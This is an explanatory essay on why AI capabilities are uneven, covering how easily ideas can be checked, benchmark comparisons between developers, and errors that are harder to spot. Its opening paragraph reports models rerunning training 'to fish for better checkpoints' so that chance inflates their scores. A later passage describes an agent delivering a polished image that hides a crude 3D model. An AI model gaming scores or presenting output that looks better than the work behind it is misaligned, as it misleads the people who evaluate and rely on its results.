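Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their written reasoning shows that both recognized this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning was a poor way to find a new technique but a sensible way to get a high score. Owen and Bye can't tell how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. If the models were after the score, they were no longer trying to do the research, so a better research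 plan would not have corrected an error.

### Why the profile is uneven

Strangely, AI can settle a question that had been open for half a century but can't plan a pilot experiment. Task length doesn't seem to explain this. Long tasks do leave more room for mistakes, and length predicts difficulty within some fields, such as coding. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI succeeds no less often on tasks that took professionals longer, and if anything slightly more often. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

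How easily ideas can be checked explains more. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a good new idea. A system that makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing at least one good idea, and it will find that idea if it can check every attempt. If it has to choose an attempt at random, its chance of choosing a good one is 0.1%. A system that rarely has good ideas can therefore make great discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and still do unoriginal work elsewhere.

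The check also has to be reliable. In the same example, about 5 of the 5,000 attempts are good. If the check wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones, about 50 bad attempts get through, and only one in 11 of the attempts that pass is good. Owen and Bye's task had a numerical score, but random variation could raise it, so rerunning the same method seemed to help.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that fits this explanation. The agents of 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. They reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but they had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. This is what the error-correction argument predicts, in a setting where running code could expose the error.

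Answers that are easy to check also help during training, because developers can reward correct ones automatically, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Forecasts, on which the best bots now match expert teams, can also be scored clearly once the events have happened.

Differences between developers suggest that training has an effect of its own. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch's index by subject:

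| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6.2 Astra also set the record in mathematics, with 170. Both companies can check programs equally easily, so ease of checking can't explain why the two models have different strengths. The other gaps are only a few points, but the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra on Epoch's office work is harder to dismiss.

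Models from different companies also share weaknesses. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports on tasks in which agents had to follow a company's policies. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. If the pattern holds more widely, though, people who study one model's mistakes can predict some of another's.

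Many of the remaining failures on freelance work may simply come from trouble operating professional software, which the Center for AI Safety considers among the weakest skills of current agents. An agent that can't use a 3D design program properly will produce poor designs however well it reasons, and will also struggle to inspect them.

### Are visible errors shrinking or moving to harder tasks?

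Errors on a fixed set of tasks are clearly shrinking. The Remote Labor Index has used the same projects since it began, and the best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The same change is proportionally smaller when measured by the share of projects in which the professional's work was better, which fell by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

Epoch's set of tasks, by contrast, can change. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, average scores can stay well below 100% for years even as people find fewer ways to improve on the models' everyday work.

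The remaining errors are also harder to see. One freelance project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to find that it was crude and untextured. In another project, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that was much better than earlier AI attempts, but a close look showed that the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional. A client might have missed either problem.

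Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, called it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He still found important areas in which it fell well behind people, but he writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors.

An error that is hard to describe is also hard to predict. An editor may see at once that a model's report is worse than her own without being able to say beforehand what will be wrong with the next one. She can still improve each report, so the model is not instrumentally efficient relative to her. But she can't give its developers a general rule for correcting the errors, so they could only train the model on her corrections and hope that it learns to avoid them.
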